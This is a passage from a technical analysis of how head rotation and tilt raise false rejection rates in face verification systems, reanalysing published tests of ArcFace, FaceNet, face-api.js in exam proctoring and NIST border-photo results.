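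Öztürk and Marcel attribute the difference to pose alone, which is fair if "pose" includes the side effects of turning the head. They aligned all the pictures with the standard five landmarks, so some of the drop could come from badly aligned profiles rather than from how the network handles a good crop. In a separate comparison, poor image quality caused a similar but smaller drop of 1.6 standard deviations.

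Leroy and colleagues generated more than 120,000 pictures of 40 artificial faces, varying one attribute at a time, such as lighting, hair colour, age or head angle. They then checked whether a small change in an attribute moved neighbouring embeddings of the same face in the same direction. Head angle and age produced the most consistent movement in FaceNet, ArcFace and a related network, AdaFace. This suggests that turning the head shifts the embedding systematically instead of adding random noise. The measure ignores the size of the movement, so it doesn't show the yaw at which a face would cross a threshold.

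### From distance to error rate

Let D be the distance between the two images of a genuine pair, and t the threshold. The false non-match rate at a given yaw is the probability that D exceeds t:

FNMR(yaw) = P(D > t, given the yaw)

The threshold does not depend on the yaw, so turning the head affects the FNMR only through the distribution of D. Suppose that a verifier has a threshold of 0.60 and that the genuine distances at each angle follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.10. All these numbers are invented. As the head turns, only the mean changes:

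| Mean genuine distance | Position of the threshold | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2.5 standard deviations above the mean | 0.6% |
| 0.45 | 1.5 above | 7% |
| 0.55 | 0.5 above | 31% |
| 0.65 | 0.5 below | 69% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 below | 93% |

The mean distance increases by 0.10 with each row, but the FNMR rises by 6 percentage points at the top of the table and by 38 near the threshold. A steadily growing distance therefore produces a sudden jump in the FNMR when it passes the threshold. Such a jump between two angles does not prove that the visible face changed suddenly, for example because an eye disappeared behind the nose.

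The point where majority failure begins follows from the definition of the median. Half of the genuine distances lie above the median and half below it. If the median is lower than t, at most half of the distances can exceed t. If it is higher than t, at least half of them do. Leaving aside exact ties, the FNMR passes 50% at the yaw where

median genuine distance = t

This holds for any distribution, but the mean is not a reliable substitute. For example, if 60% of genuine pairs have a distance of 0.55 and the other 40% have a distance of 0.80, the mean is 0.65. That is above the threshold of 0.60, but the FNMR is only 40%.

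Under this rule, the yaw at which most same-person comparisons fail also depends on the threshold. If the median distance rises by 0.01 for every 2° of yaw, tightening the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 lowers that yaw by 20° for the same network and photographs. The shift is larger when the median rises more slowly.

The wider the spread of distances, the more gradually the FNMR rises with yaw. At the same rate of 0.01 per 2°, the FNMR climbs from 16% to 84% over 40° of yaw if the standard deviation is 0.10, and over 20° if it is 0.05. Two verifiers can therefore reach an FNMR of 50% at the same angle while one rejects many more people than the other at smaller angles.

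Anything else that increases the distance leaves less margin below the threshold. Deng and colleagues found that age gaps widen the angles between genuine pairs, as pose gaps do. Someone with an old passport photograph may therefore start closer to the threshold when looking straight ahead, and cross it after a smaller turn. Tests that use recent reference images would not measure this effect.

### When there is no distance to compare

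Missed faces add to the rejections. Let p be the share of genuine probes at a given yaw in which the detector finds no face. If the system treats a missed face as a rejection, then

total rejection rate = p + (1 − p) × FNMR among the faces it finds

In the table row with a mean of 0.55, the FNMR is 31% and the median is still below the threshold. If the detector misses 30% of the faces at that angle, the total failure rate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.31, or about 52%. Most attempts then fail, although the network would have accepted most pairs if the detector had missed none. The median rule still works if one counts each missed face as a pair with an infinite distance.

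In Aila's tests, MegaMatcher's detector missed more than half of the faces beyond 40°. At that miss rate, most verifications will fail even with a better network or a different threshold. A more permissive threshold can accept a genuine pair whose distance is slightly too large, but a missed face requires a better detector or a new photograph.

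## Error rates of five verifiers from 15 to 90 degrees

In their study of exam software, Burgess and colleagues measured how often five verifiers reject the right person at twelve head angles. A program that photographs candidates at random moments will catch some of them looking away, and the researchers wanted to know how often it would then fail to recognise an honest candidate. Their results are detailed enough to estimate the yaw at which each verifier begins to reject most genuine pairs. They also report how many strangers the verifiers accept, which changes how the rejections should be interpreted.

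### How the test worked

The photographs came from Multi-PIE and covered all 337 people in it. The reference image showed the face from the front, and the probes showed the same person at yaws of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° and 90° to either side. The test made about 151,000 comparisons, which, if spread evenly, is about 12,600 for each angle on each side, or 37 per person.

Comparing one person 37 times gives less information than comparing 37 people once. In the worst case, the repeats add no information, and the results are only as precise as those from a sample of 337. The margin of error would then be about five percentage points for a rate near 50% and about two for a rate near 5%.

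In the Multi-PIE studio, people sit still while cameras around them take pictures from different angles. The face has the same geometry in these pictures as it would if the person had turned their head. But when a candidate at home turns towards a window, the light on their face also changes, which doesn't happen when they sit still. The test also leaves out pitch, although people tip their heads forward to look at a keyboard or at notes on the desk.

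Four of the five verifiers use research networks: FaceNet, VGG-Face from the University of Oxford (2015), OpenFace from Carnegie Mellon University (2016) and ArcFace. Burgess and colleagues chose them for their accuracy on the LFW benchmark. The fifth is face-api.js, the free software that Examplify uses to check candidates, with one of its publicly available pretrained models. According to *face api*, a copy of its documentation, the network turns each face into 128 numbers and is equivalent to the one in dlib, an older open-source library. The included landmark models were trained on about 35,000 face images.

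These are all older public models. Some were already seven years old when Burgess and colleagues presented their results at the USENIX Security conference in August 2022, so the error rates do not describe a good commercial verifier of 2026.

Burgess and colleagues do not give the distance thresholds or explain how they handled pictures in which the software found no face. Both affect every rate in the paper. They may have counted a missed face as a rejection, left the pair out, or given the network the uncropped picture. They name a public repository, WWP22/AIVerify, for their code and image selections, but it was not accessible in December 2026.

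The paper also does not name the software that ran the four research networks. One candidate is deepface, a free package that includes all four. Burgess and colleagues cite an earlier paper by its developers for the LFW scores, but that does not establish that they used the package. It would matter if they did, because Serengil warns in *deepface* that its versions can perform differently from the originals. Some are re-implementations, and the package may detect faces or prepare images differently. Its OpenFace scores 78.7%, compared with 92.9% in the original study, and its ArcFace scores 96.7% instead of 99.5%. Serengil also reports that face detection can raise accuracy by up to 42%, and alignment can raise it by up to 6%. An ArcFace error rate in this test therefore describes one particular version of ArcFace, used with an unknown detector and threshold.

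### Rejections at each angle

The table gives the FNMR for both directions of the turn. The first number in each cell is for the negative angle (for example −15°) and the second for the positive one.

| Yaw | FaceNet | VGG-Face | OpenFace | ArcFace | face-api.js |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9.0% / 7.2% | 4.5% / 3.2% | 5.0% / 4.2% | 9.9% / 7.4% | 0.84% / 1.2% |
| 30° | 21% / 19% | 6.2% / 5.0% | 11% / 9.9% | 19% / 19% | 2.8% / 5.8% |
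| 45° | 45% / 47% | 17% / 22% | 36% / 42% | 53% / 58% | 1.6% / 2.8% |
| 60° | 69% / 69% | 44% / 41% | 57% / 50% | 85% / 85% | 7.3% / 9.5% |
| 75° | 72% / 73% | 49% / 37% | 50% / 63% | 90% / 90% | 32% / 42% |
| 90° | 73% / 73% | 35% / 45% | 72% / 73% | 91% / 91% | 80% / 79% |

At 15°, every verifier accepts at least 90% of genuine pairs. The false non-match rates (FNMRs) of the four research networks climb steeply between 30° and 60°, with ArcFace's rising from 19% to 85%. Beyond 60°, ArcFace and FaceNet have less room to get worse, and their rates level off. The FNMR of face-api.js climbs steeply only after 60°. Averaged over the two directions, it is 8% at 60°, 37% at 75° and 80% at 90°.

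At 30°, FaceNet rejects about 20% of genuine pairs and face-api.js about 4%, a difference an exam candidate would notice. Burgess and colleagues therefore overrate the research networks when they describe them as roughly equivalent to face-api.js up to 30°.

The rates do not always rise with the angle. VGG-Face rejects 49% of pairs at −75° but only 35% at −90°, and OpenFace rejects fewer at −75° than at −60°. The rates can also differ by more than ten points between the two directions at the same angle, as they do for OpenFace and VGG-Face at 75°. The sample of people alone cannot explain gaps this large. Faces are nearly symmetrical, so something other than the angle must have differed between the two sides, perhaps the lighting, the cameras or the success of the face detector. The rate for face-api.js falls by only two points on average between 30° and 45°, which could be chance.

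The error rates limit how many rejections missed faces could explain. If the researchers counted missed faces as rejections, a verifier's FNMR cannot be lower than the share of faces its detector missed. The face-api.js detector would then have missed at most 3% of faces at 45° and 10% at 60°. If the four research networks also shared one detector, VGG-Face's low FNMR would mean that detector missed at most 43% of faces at 60°, averaged over both directions. ArcFace rejected 85% at that angle, so at least about half of its rejections would have come from pairs in which the software found a face but the distance was too large. If the researchers instead left missed faces out, all the rejections came from distances that were too large.

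### Rotation compared with lighting and expression

The study includes three other tests on Multi-PIE. In the lighting test, the reference image is well lit, and four probes show the same person under different lights, two of them extreme. In the expression test, the reference face is neutral, while the person in the probe smiles, squints, screams or looks surprised or disgusted. The session test compares pictures from different visits to the studio. The average FNMRs are:

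| Verifier | Rotation | Lighting | Expression | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 48% | 20% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| VGG-Face | 26% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| OpenFace | 39% | 11% | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| ArcFace | 58% | 14% | 11% | 11% |
| face-api.js | 22% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 9.2% |

Rotation has the highest average error rate for every verifier, but that average gives equal weight to all twelve angles, and half of those are 60° or more. Few people spend half an exam with their head turned that far. Averaging only the four angles up to 30° gives 14% for FaceNet, 5% for VGG-Face, 8% for OpenFace, 14% for ArcFace and 3% for face-api.js. Turns of that size cause no more rejections than the lighting changes do, except with VGG-Face. The lighting results are also uneven. FaceNet rejected 34% of pairs under one of the extreme lights and 13% under its mirror image, and face-api.js rejected 17% and 2.9%.

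The face-api.js verifier rejected about 9% of pairs across sessions and 10% across expressions, but only 1% with the head at 15° and 2% at 45°. Turning the head is unlikely to make a person easier to recognise. A more plausible explanation is that the frontal and turned pictures in the rotation test came from the same session, with the same haircut, beard and make-up, while the other tests often compared pictures from different days. The paper does not confirm this.

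If it is correct, the rotation test is a fair model of checks during an exam, where the software compares new pictures with one from the start of the same sitting. It would understate the rejections at a border gate or anywhere else that software compares a turned face with an old photograph. The time between sessions itself made little difference. For all five verifiers, the FNMR was slightly lower when the two pictures were three sessions apart than when they were one apart. Burgess and colleagues suspect that changes in hair and beards matter more than elapsed time.

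### Where majority failure begins

In the appendix, Burgess and colleagues list the angle at which each verifier begins to reject most people. ArcFace reaches that point at 45°, FaceNet and OpenFace at 60° and face-api.js at around 90°, while VGG-Face never does. In the main text, they give a single figure of 60° for the four research networks, which is too high for ArcFace and wrong for VGG-Face.

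These angles are simply the first tested ones at which the rate reached about 50%, so the true crossing can lie up to 15° earlier. Drawing a straight line between neighbouring angles gives a better estimate. One first averages the two directions, then finds the tested angles on either side of 50%:

yaw at 50% = lower angle + 15° × (50% − lower FNMR) / (higher FNMR − lower FNMR)

ArcFace averages 19% at 30° and 55.5% at 45°, so its line crosses 50% at 30° + 15° × 31/36.5, or about 43°. The other crossings follow in the same way:

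| Verifier | Angle given by Burgess and colleagues | Average FNMR at the neighbouring angles | Estimated crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 45° | 19% at 30°, 56% at 45° | 43° |
| FaceNet | 60° | 46% at 45°, 69% at 60° | 48° |
| OpenFace | 60° | 39% at 45°, 54% at 60° | 56° |
| face-api.js | about 90° | 37% at 75°, 80% at 90° | 80° |
| VGG-Face | never | highest value 43%, at 75° | none |

Replacing the straight line with an S-shaped curve, based on normally distributed distances, moves each estimate by less than half a degree. Treating the two directions separately has a larger effect, with the crossings for ArcFace, FaceNet and face-api.js differing by one to three degrees between the sides. OpenFace crosses 50% at 55° on one side and just reaches it at 60° on the other, so its estimate is the least certain. At each crossing, the median distance between genuine pairs equals the verifier's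 threshold.

FaceNet shows why the estimate is useful. Its listed angle is 60°, but it already rejects 46% of genuine pairs at 45°, and the line crosses 50% before 48°. FaceNet and ArcFace are 15° apart in the appendix but only about 5° apart by the estimate.

ArcFace's early failure is surprising, because the copy that de Freitas Pereira and colleagues tested rejected no genuine pairs at 45° on photographs from the same dataset. The crossings above depend on each verifier's detector, alignment and threshold as well as its network, so they can differ between verifiers that use the same network.

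### How many strangers the same verifiers accept

At a full profile, VGG-Face rejects 40% of genuine pairs, and the other four verifiers reject 73% or more. Its rate is lower mainly because it accepts most pairs, whether or not they show the same person. On Multi-PIE it accepted 83% of impostor pairs.

To measure the FMR, Burgess and colleagues took the 264 people who had attended more than one session and compared each with 50 others. They did the same on three other datasets, MORPH-II, which contains government photographs, and LFWA+ and VGGFace2, which contain pictures taken in everyday settings.

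| Verifier | Multi-PIE | MORPH-II | LFWA+ | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 83% | 78% | 68% | 42% |
| OpenFace | 77% | 72% | 62% | 63% |
| FaceNet | 50% | 14% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| ArcFace | 48% | 2.2% | 0.54% | 1.2% |
| face-api.js | 19% | 21% | 0.69% | 0.42% |

None of the rates on Multi-PIE would be acceptable in a security system. NIST's guidance on digital identity allows one false match in 10,000, and face-api.js, the strictest of the five, made false matches at 1,900 times that rate. Burgess and colleagues conclude that the verifiers with the lowest FNMRs provide "little more than security theatre", because they would accept most people hired to sit someone else's exam.

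VGG-Face and OpenFace accept most strangers on nearly every dataset. FaceNet and ArcFace accept about half of them on Multi-PIE and far fewer on the other datasets. One likely reason is that Multi-PIE's studio photographs share a background, camera and lights, so two strangers look more alike in them than in casual photographs.

The choice of pictures may also have raised the FMR. The paper does not say which views it used, but it counts about 172,000 comparisons, or 13 for each of the 13,200 pairs formed by comparing 264 people with 50 others each. Multi-PIE has 13 viewpoints from one profile to the other, so the researchers may have compared each pair once from every viewpoint, with both heads turned the same way. If so, the FMR would be higher than in a test with frontal faces only, because Cao and colleagues found that false matches were concentrated among pairs in which both heads were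 turned far to the side.

In this test, FaceNet rejected fewer genuine pairs than ArcFace at large turns. The two accept almost the same share of impostors (FMRs of 50% and 48%), so their FNMRs are directly comparable. They are equally good at 30°, but at 60° FaceNet rejects 69% of genuine pairs and ArcFace rejects 85%. At 90° the gap is 18 points.

Face-api.js accepted fewer impostors than the other four verifiers, and up to 75° it also had the lowest average FNMR. A looser threshold cannot explain lower rates of both errors. Either its network separated these faces better or it worked with better crops. It rejected more genuine pairs than FaceNet, OpenFace and VGG-Face only at 90°, where its stricter threshold may be part of the reason.

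The high FMRs also affect the angles of majority failure. Keeping impostors out would require much stricter thresholds, which cannot lower the FNMR. With the same networks and photographs, majority failure would then begin no later than the estimated 43°, 48°, 56° and 80°, and probably earlier. VGG-Face never reached majority failure at the setting Burgess and colleagues used, where it accepted five out of six strangers, but it would at a strict enough threshold.

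### When a turned face does no better than a stranger

A program that ignored both photographs and accepted 83% of all pairs at random would have an FMR of 83%, the same as VGG-Face, and an FNMR of 17% at every angle. A verifier with the same FMR is useful only if it rejects genuine pairs less often than that. VGG-Face meets this standard at 30°, where its average FNMR is 5.6%, but not at 45°, where it is 19.5%.

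The same comparison works for any verifier. The random program rejects the same share of genuine and impostor pairs, so the verifier draws level with it when

FNMR(yaw) = 1 − FMR

Interpolating between the tested angles as before gives the yaw at which this happens:

| Verifier | Impostor pairs rejected | Yaw at which it rejects as many genuine pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFace | 23% | 37° |
| VGG-Face | 17% | 42° |
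| ArcFace | 52% | 44° |
| FaceNet | 50% | 48° |
| face-api.js | 81% | not reached; 80% at 90° |

Four of the five verifiers reach this point between roughly 37° and 48°. Beyond it, they reject the right person with a turned head more often than they reject a stranger in the impostor test. The verifiers also reach this point in a different order from the one in which they start rejecting most genuine pairs. OpenFace does not reject most genuine pairs until about 56°, but it matches the random program almost 20° earlier because it rejects so few pairs, whether genuine or impostor.

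This calculation is only a rough guide because it combines two test sets. The rotation test used all 337 people, while the impostor test used 264 of them in views that the paper does not specify. If the impostor test included profiles that raised the FMR, the verifiers would reject more frontal strangers than the table assumes, and the crossings against those strangers would come at larger angles.

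The comparison describes verifiers that use the same threshold for every picture, as ordinary ones do. The crossings do not prove that the networks cannot recognise a face at 45°, which would require a comparison with impostors whose heads are turned by the same amount. Those impostors would probably be farther from a frontal reference image than frontal impostors are, and a threshold chosen for 45° might still separate them well from genuine matches at that angle.

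### What the rates mean during an exam

Examplify runs face-api.js once before the exam and, if the institution has switched this on, again at random intervals during it, comparing each new picture with the candidate it admitted. Over these later checks, even a low FNMR adds up. If each check wrongly rejects the candidate with probability r, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one rejection in n checks is

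1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With 20 checks, a number chosen for illustration, this gives:

| Rejections per check | A comparable rate in the test | Chance of at least one rejection in 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | face-api.js at 15° | 18% |
| 5% | OpenFace at 15° | 64% |
| 10% | OpenFace at 30° | 88% |
| 20% | FaceNet at 30° | 99% |

A verifier that is right 95% of the time would thus flag nearly two thirds of honest candidates at least once.

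In practice the checks are not independent, because they all use the same reference image and some people score closer to the threshold than others. In the extreme case, a 5% FNMR could mean that the software rejects the same 5% of candidates at every check and nobody else. The share of candidates with at least one flag therefore lies between 5% and 64%. The average is one flag per candidate in both cases, but in the extreme case 5% of candidates receive all the flags. That may be worse, since a reviewer who sees 20 flags for one candidate is more likely to suspect cheating than one who sees a single flag.

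Candidates also turn their heads by different amounts during an exam. Suppose a candidate is looking 45° to the side at two of the 20 checks. If the checks are independent, those two give a 71% chance of a rejection with FaceNet and about a 4% chance with face-api.js. The study did not film anyone sitting an exam, so it did not measure how often candidates turn that far.

Burgess and colleagues write that most students would fail verification in the more extreme conditions they tested. For turned heads and face-api.js, the software Examplify uses, this applies only beyond about 80°, when the candidate is almost in profile. In the initial comparison, face-api.js had an average FNMR of 11.47% across the four datasets, ranging from 0.66% on MORPH-II to 22% on LFWA+. Its FNMR for heads turned by 60° was lower, at 8%. The two figures come from different kinds of photographs, so the comparison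 is loose, but it suggests that the program is less likely to reject a candidate because of a moderate head turn than because of an unhelpful ID photo.

The study cannot show whether turned heads lead to more rejections in some racial groups than in others. Burgess and colleagues compared groups on the other three datasets but left out Multi-PIE because it contains too few people from some groups.

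When impostors are rare, most flags will concern honest candidates. Suppose one check in 100 shows an impostor and the software catches every one. In 10,000 checks, it raises 100 correct flags. If the honest candidates all have their heads turned by 30°, face-api.js rejects 4.3% of the other 9,900 checks, which adds about 426 false flags. Only 19% of the flags would then point to an impostor. With FaceNet, which rejects 20% at that angle, the share would be about 5%, and a reviewer would have to look at about 20 flagged exams to find one impostor.

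## Other measurements, and why the same model fails at different angles

At a yaw of 45°, the copy of ArcFace that Burgess and colleagues tested rejected about 56% of genuine pairs. The copy that de Freitas Pereira and colleagues tested rejected none, even though they used a far stricter threshold. The name of a network is therefore a poor guide to the yaw at which a verifier fails.

### Five frontal photographs and one strict threshold

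De Freitas Pereira and colleagues gave the verifier five frontal photographs of each person instead of one. It averaged the embeddings of the five photographs and compared the result with probes at every 15° of yaw, up to a full profile on both sides. The verifier used hand-labelled landmarks and a single threshold for all angles, set at an FMR of 0.1%.

The researchers tested four neural networks. ArcFace-100 comes from InsightFace, the project that publishes ArcFace's code. Idiap-ResNet50, from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, is a smaller network also trained with ArcFace's method. Zoo-AttentionNet comes from FaceX-Zoo, a public collection of face networks, and the fourth is a public version of FaceNet. For comparison, the researchers added 2014-ISV, a statistical method with hand-designed features that had performed best in their own tests eight years earlier.

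| Network | FNMR at 45° | FNMR at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace-100 | 0% | about 35% |
| Idiap-ResNet50 | about 6% | about 60% |
| Zoo-AttentionNet | about 6% | about 100% |
| FaceNet | about 35% | not given |

All of them performed well at turns of up to 15°. At 30°, the FNMR of 2014-ISV was already above 40%, while the four networks still performed well. The 30° limit that researchers reported in 2001 also dates from the era of hand-designed features and no longer applies.

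The sample had only 65 test subjects. If each counts once, zero rejections are compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 4.5%, and a rate of 6% means about four people. ArcFace-100's lead over Idiap-ResNet50 and Zoo-AttentionNet at 45° could therefore be chance, but its lead over FaceNet, which rejected about 23 of the 65, is too large to be chance.

The figures for 90° have a different problem because de Freitas Pereira and colleagues give two accounts that are hard to reconcile. In their results, they write that ArcFace-100 and Idiap-ResNet50 got worse slowly, reaching error rates of 35% and 60% respectively at 90°. In their discussion, they write that only Idiap-ResNet50 and FaceNet escaped an abrupt drop in performance between 45° and 60°, and that Idiap-ResNet50 worked reasonably well up to 75°. A mix-up of names in the results would explain the conflict: FaceNet may have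 gone from 35% to 60% and Idiap-ResNet50 from 6% to 35%, while ArcFace-100's performance dropped abruptly, as Zoo-AttentionNet's did. This is a guess, but the conflict makes the 35% too doubtful to use as ArcFace-100's error rate in profile. Its 0% at 45° fits both accounts.

Zoo-AttentionNet's FNMR was about 6% at 45° but rose towards 100% at larger angles, where the test aligned faces by one eye and a mouth corner instead of both eyes. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues suspect that the alignment caused this rise. They knew how the developers of Idiap-ResNet50 and FaceNet had aligned profiles but had to guess for the other two models, and they expect that Zoo-AttentionNet would do better with a better guess.

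Idiap-ResNet50, Zoo-AttentionNet and ArcFace-100 all received crops with the same landmark positions. Idiap-ResNet50 worked adequately with these crops, so they are usable, but they may not suit a network trained on profiles that were cropped differently. The comparison does not prove that alignment caused the collapse, because the networks also differ in design and training pictures. Testing Zoo-AttentionNet on the same profiles with several different crops would be more convincing.

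### Why two copies of ArcFace disagree

In a third test, reported in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021) measured six systems on Multi-PIE, also at an FMR of 0.1%. They mainly wanted to know whether artificial faces could replace real ones in such tests. On the real photographs, ArcFace rejected 55% of genuine pairs, averaged over all the views.

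That is close to the 58% that Burgess and colleagues found for ArcFace over their twelve angles. It fits less well with the later Idiap test. If ArcFace-100 rejected nobody up to 45° and at most 35% in each view beyond that, its average over the same twelve angles was at most 18%. If it instead rejected nearly everyone beyond 45°, the average could have been close to 50%, and the two Idiap tests would roughly agree on the effect of rotation.

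They would still disagree about faces that had not turned at all. All three groups also tested changes of expression, such as a smile or a scream:

| Test of ArcFace | FNMR, changed expressions | FNMR at 45° | FNMR, all yaws | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgess and colleagues | 11% | 56% | 58% | 48% |
| Colbois and colleagues | 30% | not given | 55% | 0.1% |
| de Freitas Pereira and colleagues | about 1% | 0% | not given | about 0.1% |

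The expression results range from about 1% to 30%, although the network has the same name and the photographs come from the same dataset. A hidden eye or a badly aligned profile cannot explain this range. Differences between recording sessions might explain part of it, but the verifiers probably also differed in something that affects every face they process. The candidates are the threshold, the number of reference images, the face detector, the alignment and the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

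A difference in threshold is the easiest explanation to rule out. Burgess and colleagues' ArcFace had an FMR above 0.1% on all four of their datasets, so its threshold was looser than the one in the 2022 test, yet it rejected far more genuine pairs. At an FMR of 0.1%, its FNMR at 45° would have been at least 56% and probably much higher, so the gap between the two copies is wider than it looks.

Five reference images help, but probably not enough. Let q be the cosine similarity between a probe and each of the five frontal embeddings, and c the similarity between any two of those five. If all embeddings have length 1, the similarity between the probe and their average is

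q / √((1 + 4c)/5)

With c = 0.8, a similarity of 0.30 becomes 0.33. With c = 0.6, which would mean the frontal pictures vary a lot, it becomes 0.36. Impostor similarities can rise too, which cancels some of the gain. Averaging protects against one bad reference image, such as one taken mid-blink, but five frontal pictures still contain no side view. Averaging alone therefore seems unlikely to bring an FNMR of 56% down to zero.

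The face detector could matter more, because the test with hand-labelled landmarks did not need one. If the four research networks of Burgess and colleagues shared a detector and each missed face counted as a rejection, VGG-Face's FNMR again sets the limit: at 45°, the detector missed at most 19.5% of faces. ArcFace must then have rejected at least

(55.5 − 19.5) / (100 − 19.5) = 45%

of the faces that the detector did find. Under these assumptions, missed faces explain less than half of the gap. The limit does not hold if the software passed the whole uncropped photograph to the network whenever it found no face. VGG-Face accepted most strangers, so it could have accepted many of those pictures as well, while ArcFace rejected them.

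The remaining possible explanations are the weights and the alignment. ArcFace is a training method, and networks trained with it can differ in size, design and training images. In tests by Colbois and colleagues, the original ArcFace rejected 55% of genuine pairs over all views, while a version they describe as retrained on VGGFace2, a dataset with varied poses, rejected 40%. Two networks from another family, Inception-ResNet v1 and v2, were both trained on the same dataset but rejected 50% and 26%. Networks with nearly the same name can therefore differ by 15 to 24 percentage points.

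Alignment can do similar damage, and it also affects frontal faces if the crop differs from the one used in training. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues report that ArcFace's developers later changed the alignment procedure, and that the popular older networks, including one they tested, are no longer online. Someone who downloads "ArcFace" today may get different weights that expect a different crop.

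Differences in weights and alignment are the most likely explanation, since either can raise the FNMR for both frontal and turned faces. The published results do not separate the two. Separating them would require running both copies on identical crops of the same photographs.

The angle at which a network begins to fail most of the time varies between tests, even for the same named network. For ArcFace, it was about 43° in the test by Burgess and colleagues. In the 2022 test, ArcFace reached that point somewhere after 45° or never, depending on which account of the profile results is right. The two FaceNet tests gave closer results, 46% and 35% at a yaw of 45°, although the second used a much stricter threshold.

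### What a separate threshold for each angle hides

Error rates dropped sharply when de Freitas Pereira and colleagues gave each angle its own threshold, because turning the head shifts the distances for impostor pairs as well as genuine ones. In an invented example, genuine distances for frontal probes average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.1% of impostor pairs lie below 0.60. A threshold of 0.60 then rejects 0.6% of genuine pairs. For profile probes, genuine distances average 0.70 with the same spread, and 0.1% of impostor pairs lie below 0.72. The old threshold of 0.60 rejects 84% of genuine profile pairs. Raising it to 0.72 cuts that to 42%, so most genuine pairs are now accepted, although the network is no better at recognising faces.

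A deployed verifier, with its single threshold, would reject the 84%. If it adopted 0.72 for everything, it would accept more frontal impostors.

The demonstration used 64 people and one probe per person at each angle, which gives 64 × 63 = 4,032 impostor pairs per angle, and 0.1% of those is four pairs. More pictures per person would add pairs but no new people. A threshold that depends on so few lookalikes can easily be somewhat too loose or too strict, so the sharp drop across the angles is more reliable than the exact error rate at any one of them.

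Frontal-profile benchmarks have the same flaw. The widely used Celebrities in Frontal-Profile has one set of frontal pairs and another that pairs frontal faces with profiles. Researchers usually score the two sets separately, each with its own threshold, and de Freitas Pereira and colleagues cite a reported accuracy of more than 94%. If the set contains equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs and both kinds of error are equally common, 94% accuracy means an FNMR of 6% at an FMR of 6%. That FMR is 60 times the 0.1% in the Idiap test. At a threshold strict enough for security, the same network could falsely reject many more profiles.

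Many benchmarks also set the threshold on the same pictures used for the score. When de Freitas Pereira and colleagues tried this as well, the error rates tended to fall further.

### Nodding, and turns in smaller steps

The tests so far varied only yaw. *Pose Impact Estimation on Face Recognition using 3D-Aware Synthetic Data* (Grimmer, Rathgeb and Busch, 2023) combined yaw with pitch. It used EG3D, a program that builds a three-dimensional face and renders it from different directions, to generate 144 views of each of 1,000 artificial people. The five verifiers that compared these with the frontal view were ArcFace, three other research networks (MagFace, CurricularFace and AdaFace) and a commercial product, Cognitec's FaceVACS.

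All five verifiers were stable when yaw and pitch both stayed within 20°. Errors rose at larger angles, especially when both were large. Pitch raised errors more than yaw did for every verifier. When pitch exceeded 30° in the direction the researchers call positive, the FNMR passed 80% in some cases. They used a lenient FMR of 1%, and a stricter threshold would not have lowered the FNMR.

Grimmer and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the similarity scores. For ArcFace, each degree of pitch lowered the similarity by about 0.011, and each degree of yaw lowered it by 0.006 to 0.009, depending on the side. A 30° nod therefore lowers the similarity by about 0.34, and a 30° turn lowers it by 0.19 to 0.26. Two verifiers with the same threshold for frontal faces could tolerate quite different nods if one gives frontal faces higher similarity scores.

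The actual angles were much smaller than the generator's settings suggest. When Grimmer and colleagues requested a yaw of 90°, a separate program that estimates head pose measured 45° on one side and 34° on the other, so the results do not cover profile views. Pitch reached only 34° in one direction and 21° in the other.

Even the corrected angles may be inaccurate. Similarity fell about 40% faster per degree on the side that reached 34° than on the side that reached 45°. A similar difference would appear if the faces had turned equally far both ways and the program had underestimated the angle on one side.

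Error rates measured on artificial faces can also be misleading. Colbois and colleagues built an artificial version of Multi-PIE, and ArcFace's FNMR on it was 51%, close to the 55% on real photographs. But Inception-ResNet v2 rejected 44% of the artificial pairs and only 26% of the real ones. The researchers also used photographs at yaws of up to 45° to derive their method for turning the artificial heads, while the pose protocol in the later Idiap study goes up to 90°. ArcFace's similar averages may have come from different ranges of angles, so their agreement could be partly coincidental.

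Scans of real people avoid some of these problems. In *Head poses and grimaces*, Urbanová, Goldmann and colleagues (2024) scanned 41 people in three dimensions and rendered the scans as ordinary pictures, varying yaw and pitch in 5° steps up to 45°. They compared 9 nearly frontal pictures of each person with 3,610 pictures of every person in the group, which varied in pose and expression. ArcFace produced 54.6 million scores, about 1.3 million of them from genuine pairs. All of these scores come from the same 41 people, so they describe a small group in fine detail.

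Again, pitch mattered more than yaw. Tilting the head back reduced accuracy more than tipping it forward, and accuracy was lowest at an upward tilt of 45°. Urbanová and colleagues report that problems start beyond 15° of rotation, but that an upward tilt of only 10° notably reduces accuracy.

These angles are not comparable to the 43° at which the other ArcFace began to reject most people. One of the study's measures is the AUC, the probability that a random genuine pair looks more alike than a random impostor pair. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, and it falls as soon as the two groups overlap more, long before a verifier rejects half of the genuine pairs. That early drop may matter to an investigator comparing a suspect with camera footage, but someone unlocking a phone at a yaw of 15° would probably not notice it.

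### Commercial software in 2026

Academic tests of rotation still tend to use old networks. *Robust Face Recognition Under Challenging Conditions* (2025), for instance, compares FaceNet, ArcFace, OpenFace and SFace. One of its five benchmarks, CPLFW, pairs photographs with different poses, but the paper reports overall measures such as accuracy and AUC, which don't show the FNMR at a given yaw.

NIST's tests are a better guide to current products. In February 2023, the agency added a category for visa and border photographs with a yaw of at least 45°. The figures below come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a summary of the results as of 19 October 2026 by Neurotechnology, one of the competing companies. The overall list had one algorithm from each of 451 developers, but not all of them had results in every category.

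| Comparison | FMR | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with yaw of 45° or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

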